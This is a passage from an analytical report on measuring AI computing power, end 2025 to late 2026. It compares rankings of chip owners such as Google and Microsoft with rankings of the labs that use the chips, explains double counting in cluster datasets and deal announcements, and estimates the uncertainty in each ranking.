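The table applies these rules to the end of 2025, in thousands of H100e. "Unknown" means the user may rent from that owner but the amount is secret or unreported. A dash means no known rental at that date.

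| Owner | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs | SpaceXAI | Everything else | Running fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | 1,583 | Unknown | – | Unknown | 3,420 |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | – | – | – | Unknown | About 2,600 |
| Amazon | Unknown | 500–700, plus an unknown amount | – | – | – | Unknown | 1,900–2,200 |
| Meta | – | – | – | 892 | – | 828 | 1,720 |
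| Oracle | 250 or more | – | – | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 800 |
| CoreWeave | 160–510 | – | – | Unknown | – | Unknown | 781 |
| SpaceX | – | – | – | – | 554 | – | 554 |
| Other owners | Unknown | Unknown | – | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 3,300 |
| **User's total** | 1,743 | 1,190 | 1,583 | 983 | 615 | About 9,100 | About 15,200 |

The fleet sizes for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are much rougher than those for Google and Meta, because Epoch AI publishes only how many chips the first three own, not how many they have running. The table assumes that three-quarters of their chips were running, close to the 74% that Epoch AI estimates for Meta. Amazon gets a range because Epoch AI isn't sure whether its Trainium counts describe chips sold or chips installed. If they describe installed chips, the Trainium half of Amazon's fleet should not be discounted.

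The "Other owners" row uses the same three-quarters. Subtracting the named owners from Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million running H100e worldwide would be simpler, but this row would then include the errors in all the others. It would also show about 4.1 million running H100e for companies that had bought only about 4.4 million, and that 93% share is hard to believe when Google's was 69%. The mismatch arises because the 16 million comes from an earlier, simpler calculation, which implies that 80% of all chips sold were running.

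Two column totals also differ slightly from the headline estimates. The table uses 983,000 for Meta Superintelligence Labs rather than the published median of 996,000, so that the column adds up. For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI gave 615,000 when it launched AI Chip Users, the sum of 554,000 at Colossus and 61,000 at smaller sites and in rented clouds. The documentation gives 635,000 because Epoch AI allows a one-in-three chance that part of a second batch of chips at Colossus 2 was already working.

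The totals limit the possible values of the unknown cells. Anthropic's total is 1.19 million H100e, and two Amazon campuses probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 of that. The other 490,000 to 690,000 must come mostly from Google's TPUs and the Nvidia chips that Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. Google had about 1.84 million H100e left after DeepMind's share, which is enough to cover this remainder, but the split between Google and Amazon is not public.

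Subtracting Abilene's 250,000 H100e and the 160,000 to 510,000 at CoreWeave from OpenAI's total leaves 980,000 to 1.33 million. Microsoft can't have supplied more than that from its own chips unless one of the other estimates is wrong. It supplied less if OpenAI was also using other Oracle sites or other clouds. At the top of the range, OpenAI would have had about half of Microsoft's running fleet, which is consistent with Epoch AI's caution against assuming that OpenAI or Anthropic rents all of its cloud suppliers' capacity.

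### Errors in lists of clusters

In lists of individual sites, the worst double counting probably comes from adding planned clusters to working ones. Pilz and colleagues listed about 830,000 H100s and H200s in confirmed working clusters and another 920,000 H100s in planned ones, so adding the two would more than double the true figure. Epoch AI's GPU Clusters dataset has a Status field for this reason, and a total for any date should leave out every entry marked "Planned".

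Expansions also inflate a total if the old record stays in the sum. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 chips in September 2024 and had 200,000 by February 2025. If one record describes the first stage and another describes the enlarged cluster, adding them gives 300,000 chips, which is 100,000 too many. Epoch AI links such records with a "Builds Upon" field in the newer record and a "Superseded by" field in the older one. Each field has an entry in about 6% of records.

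Pilz and colleagues stop counting a cluster's older record on the date when the system in the newer record starts operating. Deleting the older record would correct the present total but erase the cluster's history. For Colossus 1, their method gives 100,000 chips at the end of 2024 and 200,000 from February 2025.

The rule for creating a new record can cause a small undercount. Epoch AI adds a record only when a cluster's performance rises by more than 20% or most of its chips change, so a cluster that grows from 100,000 chips to 119,000 keeps its old entry. The error is minor at one site, but errors of this kind always lower the total.

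Two reports about one cluster can also produce two entries, especially if one report uses the owner's name and the other uses the town's. Epoch AI marks an entry as a "Possible duplicate" if it sees a greater than 20% chance that the cluster is already in the dataset, and names the suspected match in the "Possible Duplicate Of" field. It flags whichever entry it knows less about. Pilz and colleagues used a 25% threshold in their paper and left out 92 of their 825 entries as possible duplicates.

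Either threshold is too low for someone who wants a total. If each of those 92 entries had a 25% chance of being a duplicate, about 23 would be duplicates and 69 would be separate clusters, so removing them all would drop three separate clusters for every duplicate. It is better to multiply each flagged entry's compute by the chance that it is a separate cluster, or to remove only the entries that are more likely than not to be duplicates. A low threshold does less harm in a study of how fast the largest machines are growing, which was the paper's main purpose.

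Other filters raise the same question. Of the 825 entries, Pilz and colleagues kept 470 for their analysis:

| Reason for leaving entries out | Entries |
|---|---|
| Planned | 113 |
| Too small, or otherwise outside the definition | 99 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 |
| Not clearly a single cluster | 36 |
| Existence too uncertain | 15 |

Excluding entries for the fourth reason can remove chips that a developer has. For example, the researchers believe that the Chinese developer DeepSeek likely owns 30,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, but excluded them because they may be in several places. This makes sense for a list of the largest machines, but a total of DeepSeek's compute should include those chips. Epoch AI recommends a download with these filters already applied, so anyone counting by developer should check the raw file for chips to put back.

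Adding developers' totals from different dates can count a cluster twice or omit it. Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100e, moved from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's in May 2026. Adding SpaceXAI's total for December 2025 to Anthropic's for June 2026 would therefore count it twice, while adding Anthropic's December total to SpaceXAI's June total would omit it.

Nearly every list of sites is missing some compute. Epoch AI notes that many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute, and that a typical Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no cooling fans visible from above. A sum of known sites is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, provided it has been adjusted to account for duplicates and planned capacity.

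### One project, several announcements

Large deals usually have at least three parties, and each may publish its own figure. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting to come online in 2027. Broadcom told regulators that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts through it from 2027. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* then described the deal as "a further 3.5 GW", citing CNBC. Someone working from these accounts could record several gigawatts from Anthropic's announcement and another 3.5 gigawatts from Broadcom's disclosure.

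The Broadcom filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* describes the 3.5 gigawatts "as part of the multiple gigawatts" that Anthropic had committed to, so adding them to that commitment would count them twice. heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* also treats them as part of the commitment. The correct entry is a single commitment of at least 3.5 gigawatts with Anthropic as the user. "Further" is fair if it means more than Anthropic already had. At the efficiency of Google's TPUv7, counting the 3.5 gigawatts twice would overstate the total by about 4.9 million H100e, nearly as much as Google owned at the end of 2025.

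Anthropic's earlier order for about 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026 should probably be a separate entry, since the new capacity starts a year later. Epoch AI notes that the earlier order appears to be connected to a data center that the cloud company Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic. If that data center will house the ordered chips, including both in a total would count the same computing power twice.

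OpenAI's deals from autumn 2025 are harder to add up correctly. TrendForce's *OpenAI Ramps Up Global Compute Power with NVIDIA, AMD, and Broadcom* (2025) adds 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 10 of Broadcom chips and 6 of AMD chips to get 26. That sum is sound because the three deals cover different chips. But at around the same time, OpenAI also had about 20 gigawatts of data center plans with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and others. Adding those to get 46 could count the same capacity twice.

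The Nvidia deal appears to be included in both figures, and counting it only once brings the total down to 36 gigawatts. If the AMD and Broadcom chips are also going into the planned buildings, the total could be as low as 26 gigawatts. The public terms aren't detailed enough to determine where in that range it falls.

None of this belongs in a count of working compute, since OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts. In *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, dcahn considers the deals closer to statements of intent than firm commitments, and cites a Morgan Stanley banker who called the 10-gigawatt figure "aspirational".

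Contract values can overlap too. Meta disclosed $40 billion of cloud contracts that it had signed in October 2025, while press reports of its deals with CoreWeave, Oracle and Google add up to about $44 billion. Epoch AI thinks the $40 billion is more likely to include the CoreWeave and Oracle deals than Google's, which Meta reportedly signed in August. If so, the contracts total about $50 billion, and adding the disclosed and reported values to get $84 billion would count the CoreWeave and Oracle deals twice.

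### Checks that can expose a mistake

A simple way to test an estimate is to compare a part with the whole it should fit inside. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed by early 2026 would need about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts was Trainium2, Anthropic was using:

0.7 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity

That is believable. An answer above 100% would have meant that at least one input was wrong. The true share at the end of 2025 may have been somewhat higher, because Amazon's count comes from a few weeks or months later. If only 1.2 million of the chips were running in December, Anthropic's share would have been 67%.

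The same check reveals a small flaw in Epoch AI's model of Anthropic. The model independently draws Anthropic's total power, which can be up to about 1.9 gigawatts, and Trainium2's share of it, which can be up to about 70%. When both are that high, they imply about 1.3 gigawatts of Trainium2, more than Amazon had deployed. Such combinations should be rare, so removing them would lower the top of the range but barely change the median.

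Oracle's largest project, Abilene, had about 250,000 H100e by September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of the year. About half of Oracle's purchases would therefore have gone to Abilene, which is reasonable for a company that also serves other large AI customers, such as ByteDance.

This test is weak, however, because it would rule out only a much lower estimate of Oracle's share of Nvidia's sales. If the share were below about 4%, instead of the estimated 7–8%, Abilene would have needed more chips than Oracle had bought. At 15%, Abilene would have taken a quarter of Oracle's purchases, which is also plausible. The comparison also ignores installation time. Chips running in September had mostly left Nvidia by midyear, when Oracle's purchases were smaller, so Abilene's real share of those purchases was probably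 more than half.

A price check revealed an inconsistency in the reported figures for Abilene. The Financial Times had reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 chips there, or $100,000 each. Epoch AI puts the usual cost below $50,000 per chip, including networking, so the chips should have cost about $20 billion. The $40 billion also exceeds Oracle's total capital spending of about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Epoch AI suggests that the reported sum may cover a later expansion or equipment other than computers. Dividing $40 billion by $50,000 to estimate the chip count would have given 800,000, twice the reported number.

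Checks like these can catch impossible totals, but they often miss chips credited to the wrong developer. If a tracker credited Anthropic with 100,000 H100e of Trainium2 that another Amazon customer was using, Anthropic's share of Amazon's capacity would still be well below 100%, so the check would not flag the error. Errors that affect both sides of a comparison are also hard to detect. Epoch AI converts Blackwell chips to H100e the same way for Abilene and Oracle's purchases, so a mistake in the conversion would largely cancel out.

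Secret leases are the hardest to detect. Suppose Microsoft supplied OpenAI with 200,000 H100e that were not included in OpenAI's published capacity. Those chips would be counted in Microsoft's row under "Everything else", and every row and column would still add up.

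## How the choice changes the rankings

Counting compute by use instead of ownership raises OpenAI's total from almost nothing to 1.74 million H100e and puts it first. By comparison, a secret lease of 200,000 H100e would change that total by about a tenth. The table shows both rankings for the end of 2025. The ownership figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Epoch AI, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

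| Place | By ownership | By use, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google, 4.98 million H100e | OpenAI, 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| 2 | Microsoft, just under 3.5 million | Google DeepMind, 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) |
| 3 | Amazon, about 2.5 million | Anthropic, 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
| 4 | Meta, 2.31 million | Meta Superintelligence Labs, 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) |
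| 5 | Oracle, just over 1 million | SpaceXAI, 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) |
| 6 | CoreWeave, 852,000 | No estimate |
| 7 | xAI, about 550,000 | No estimate |

OpenAI and Anthropic appear only in the ranking by use because they rent nearly all their chips. Google's lab ranks second by use, with less than a third of the compute Google owns. About 1.56 million of Google's H100e weren't yet running, and another 1.84 million ran other Google products or served outside customers.

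Meta is fourth in both columns, but its total is less than half as large when counted by use. Of its 2.31 million H100e, about 590,000 weren't running and 828,000 supported work outside the lab, while rented chips added about 91,000. SpaceXAI moves up from seventh to fifth, and its total rises slightly because the lab had all of Colossus and some compute elsewhere. Epoch AI has published two totals for SpaceXAI, 615,000 and 635,000, and it ranks fifth with either one.

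Oracle and CoreWeave drop out of the rankings because they mainly rent their chips to others. Microsoft and Amazon also drop out, but partly because Epoch AI hasn't estimated how much compute their own labs use. Epoch AI believes the five labs it covers had the most compute of any developers in 2025–2026 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Fifth place is the least certain, because Microsoft's lab would have needed only about a quarter of Microsoft's running chips to match SpaceXAI.

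### Which places could change within the error

The drop from Google's 5 million H100e to DeepMind's 1.58 million comes from the attribution convention and is far larger than the error in either figure. The order of OpenAI and DeepMind is uncertain, however, because OpenAI's whole 90% interval lies inside DeepMind's. DeepMind could have had considerably more compute than OpenAI or considerably less.

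A rough calculation shows how secure each rank is. It assumes that the errors in the five estimates are independent and lognormal, with each estimate as likely to be double the true value as half of it.

| Order by use | Lead at the median | Rough chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind | 10% | 60% |
| Google DeepMind ahead of Anthropic | 33% | 80% |
| Anthropic ahead of Meta Superintelligence Labs | 19% | 70% |
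| Meta Superintelligence Labs ahead of SpaceXAI | 62% | Over 90% |

On these assumptions, the chance that all five labs are in the right order is below one in three. Other evidence makes two of the places look even less secure. Alphabet's research spending points to about 1.8 million H100e for DeepMind, which would put it first. Anthropic's prospectus points to about 1 million, which would tie Anthropic with Meta's lab for third.

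OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more certain than their intervals suggest. The same calculation gives OpenAI about a 92% chance of having had more compute, while Epoch AI considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind". The stronger wording is reasonable because OpenAI raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025 and spent more than twice as much on cloud compute. The two compute totals also share a source of error, since both start from gigawatt figures that OpenAI supplied. If OpenAI meant facility power in both cases, both totals would fall and OpenAI would still be ahead.

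OpenAI and Google DeepMind were probably the two developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, but it is only slightly more likely than not that OpenAI ranked first. First place could also depend on how cloud-hosted inference is counted, because adding the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models might raise OpenAI's total to 2.18 million.

### Why overlapping intervals matter less for owners

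Epoch AI's intervals for Nvidia chips also overlap. It estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta owned between 1.43 and 2.38 million H100e of these chips, and Google between 0.96 and 1.59 million. Google could have owned more Nvidia compute than Meta, but the small overlap suggests that this is unlikely.

That conclusion would usually be wrong, because both estimates depend on the same total for Nvidia's sales. Let *T* be that total:

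Meta's Nvidia compute ÷ Google's = (*T* × Meta's share) ÷ (*T* × Google's share) = Meta's share ÷ Google's share

If Nvidia sold a fifth more computing power than Epoch AI estimates, Meta and Google would each own a fifth more of it, and Meta would keep its lead. At the median estimates, Meta has about 1.5 times as much Nvidia compute as Google, whatever the total. Epoch AI warns that two intervals may stop overlapping once the total is held constant.

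The ranking can still be wrong if the estimated shares are wrong. Epoch AI estimates that Meta accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 and Google for about 9%. The five hyperscalers' shares have to fit Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, so an overestimate for one company tends to mean an underestimate for another. If the estimate were two percentage points too high for Meta and two too low for Google, the two companies would have bought about the same amount that year. Meta's lead in Nvidia chips is therefore fairly secure but not certain.

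This reasoning applies only to chips from the same maker. Google is ahead of Microsoft because of its TPUs, and an error in Nvidia's sales figures wouldn't affect the TPU count. Google's lead is still safe, because even the low end of its interval, 4.25 million H100e, is well above Microsoft's total.

Third place among owners is much less certain. Amazon leads Meta by only about 8%. Roughly half of Amazon's compute is in Trainium chips and about a fifth of Meta's is in AMD chips, and errors in those counts don't cancel out.

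Network World's article could lead readers to count Trainium twice. It correctly includes the chips in its description of Amazon's fleet but later says the rankings leave them out. Adding them again would give Amazon about 3.7 million H100e and wrongly move it ahead of Microsoft.

### Shares of world compute

AI compute looks much more concentrated when counted by owner than by user. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. In a shorter post, Epoch AI rounds this share to about two-thirds.

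| Share of world compute, end of 2025 | By ownership, of 20 million H100e sold | By use, of 16 million H100e running |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | Google, 25% | OpenAI, 11% |
| Largest two | Google and Microsoft, 42% | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 21% |
| Largest five | 71% | 38% |

The two columns have different denominators because ownership figures mostly count chips sold, while use figures count chips running. The five labs' medians total about 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of the 20 million sold, 38% of the 16 million running if installation takes one quarter, or 51% of the 12 million running if it takes two.

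The 31% is too low as a measure of the labs' share of usable compute, because it is their running chips divided by a total that includes chips in warehouses and half-built data centers. The 51% is too high if installation takes two quarters, because Google and Meta would also have been running fewer chips than are counted in the 6.1 million. DeepMind's total would fall to about 1.26 million H100e and the total for Meta's lab to about 840,000, which would bring the five labs to 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million.

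The best single estimate is 38%, because the 16 million figure assumes a one-quarter delay, which is close to the middle delay in Epoch AI's models of Google and Meta. If the errors in the labs' totals are independent, the combined total is probably between 5 and 7.4 million H100e, or about 32–46% of 16 million. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the five labs probably had less than half of the world's running compute.

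Labs rent from few large suppliers, even though compute is less concentrated when counted by use. OpenAI's 11% consists largely of chips owned by Microsoft and Oracle, which are already counted in the hyperscalers' 71%. The ownership column is therefore a better guide to how few companies a developer can rent from on a large scale, while the use column better shows how much compute remains outside the leading labs for smaller developers, recommendation systems, scientific models and other work.

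### Ranking single sites

Rankings of individual data centers have the same problem, and the sites' names can make it worse. The table shows the four largest known sites by computing power in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's data.

| Site | Chip owner | Known users | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Google, Anthropic, Reflection | 946 MW | 1.11 million |
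| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 MW | 769,000 |

A reader who relied on site names would credit Abilene to its tenant and Fairwater to its owner. The name Colossus 2 shows neither its tenant nor its owner. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, the fifth-largest site by power, includes DayOne's name, but Epoch AI's summary lists no chip owner for it.

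The ranking also depends on the unit of measurement. New Carlisle ranks first by power but third by compute, because its Trainium chips supply about 790 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 for Abilene's Nvidia chips.

OpenAI has more compute at Abilene than any single lab has at Colossus 2, the largest site. After the known leases, SpaceXAI has at most about 550,000 H100e at Colossus 2. OpenAI has about 1.02 million at Abilene and Anthropic probably has most of the 818,000 at New Carlisle, so SpaceXAI would be third if these labs were ranked by the most compute each has at one site. That ranking would be more useful for judging who could run the biggest training job in one place, though Epoch AI cautions that the buildings at a site may not share a network.

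Deciding what counts as one site is partly a matter of judgment. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI combines related buildings that are less than 10 kilometers apart. "Google Pryor (North)" ranks fifth by compute, with 637,000 H100e. Its name suggests that Google has another site nearby, and combining the two could move Pryor up the list.

These rankings also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. The dataset covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so the record holder is only the largest known site.

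### Chinese companies and chips abroad

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little more than 1 million H100e. Epoch AI describes this as less than any single top US hyperscaler owned. That is clearly true of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but Oracle had about as much as all Chinese companies combined. The Chinese figure is also a combined total, so it can't be used to rank Alibaba, ByteDance or any other Chinese company as an owner.

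The figure also omits chips rented abroad, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents from an American cloud company counts toward the American company. Every 200,000 H100e rented this way would give Chinese developers the use of another 1% of the compute sold worldwide. Epoch AI has no estimate of total rentals of this kind, and its tally of compute by user doesn't yet cover Chinese labs, so neither ranking shows how those labs rank.

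Counting compute by location gives a third set of shares. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. China's share by location is about twice its 5% share by ownership. Smuggling could explain the difference, because adding the estimated 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of smuggled chips would raise the 5% to between 6.5% and 13%. The two estimates may also cover different periods, and foreign companies may own some of the chips in China.

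Counting by location would credit the cluster in Malaysia to Malaysia, so it doesn't solve the rental problem. To measure how much compute Chinese developers have, a tracker would need to start with the chips Chinese companies own, add smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad, and subtract any they rent to others.

Looking at large sites in China is a poor substitute for that calculation because it leaves out the compute Chinese companies rent elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, or about 78,000 H100e. This suggests that China had no site close in capacity to the largest American ones, at least among those Epoch AI has found.

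### What has changed since 2025

No one has published complete, comparable totals for late 2026, but the available figures suggest that both rankings have changed. The change is clearest for SpaceX, whose two Colossus campuses grew from 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025 to 1.39 million in November 2026. This raised its total by ownership to about 2.5 times its earlier level, but after the known leases, SpaceXAI had no more compute there than at the end of 2025.

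Anthropic has probably gained on OpenAI. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or almost $40 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. If its spending tripled smoothly over the year, its annual rate was about $55 billion by the middle of the third quarter. Anthropic's rate would then have been about 73% of OpenAI's, up from 44–49% at the end of 2025.

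That is a large change, but it doesn't show where Anthropic ranks by use. Anthropic's lease from SpaceX costs far more per H100e than its earlier compute did, so its share of chips may have grown more slowly than its share of spending. There is also no new total for DeepMind.

Anthropic's rank among owners depends on how a tracker treats leased TPUs. Kan and colleagues estimate that direct sales to Anthropic will make up at least 20% of TPU shipments through 2027. If sales had already reached that share in the third quarter of 2026, when Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e, Anthropic's part would be at least 400,000 H100e. Two quarters at that pace would add about as much compute as CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. But if special-purpose companies hold the chips and the tracker lists those companies as the owners, Anthropic's total would still be close to zero.

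### Does Google "control" a quarter of AI compute?

The Financial Times' *Google banks on AI edge to catch up to cloud rivals* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Google "controls about a quarter of global AI computing power". It puts Google's total at about 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs, and ranks Microsoft second with 3.2 million Nvidia GPUs.

The newspaper's quarter is Google's share of ownership, which Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* gives as around 25% of all compute sold since 2022. DeepMind had about 10% of the compute that was running, and Google had rented much of the rest of its fleet to outside customers, including DeepMind's competitors. A reader interested in the race to build better models might misread the newspaper's sentence to mean that Google's researchers have a quarter of the world's compute.

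The chip counts are also wrong, because the newspaper gives H100 equivalents (H100e) as if they were numbers of chips. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so Microsoft's 3.2 million H100e would be about 2 million GPUs if its fleet had the mix that Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI. The 3.2 million figure also leaves out Microsoft's AMD chips, which is why it is lower than the total of just under 3.5 million.

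Epoch AI used the word "control" for the five hyperscalers before the newspaper did. Others use it for tenants. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that the two labs are on track to "control" most of the world's usable computing power because they can outbid everyone else. He must mean that they will use it, since neither lab owns many chips. Both claims could be true at once if the hyperscalers own most of the world's compute and the two labs rent it.

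For Patel's forecast to hold, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to outgrow the industry by more than OpenAI did in 2025. The two labs had about 18% of running compute at the end of that year. OpenAI's compute quadrupled during 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share grew by a third. If both labs' shares kept growing at that rate each year, they would together have about 43% by the end of 2028. To reach half by then, their combined share would have to grow by about 40% a year.

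The newspaper's sentence would be more accurate as "At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the computing power of leading AI chips sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI." A ranking needs the same details, along with the uncertainty and an explanation of what each total includes. The table shows how the totals differ for Google and its lab.

| Detail | Ownership ranking | Use ranking |
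|---|---|---|
| Name | Google, meaning all of Alphabet | Google DeepMind |
| Date | End of 2025 | End of 2025 |
| Stage | Mostly chips sold | Chips running |
| Amount | 4.98 million H100e | 1.58 million H100e |
| 90% interval | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Share of world compute | 25% of 20 million sold | 10% of 16 million running |
| Treatment of rented chips | Includes chips that Google rents out | Excludes chips that Google rents out |
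| Other products | Includes chips for search, advertising and YouTube | Includes chips that run Gemini, but excludes advertising systems |
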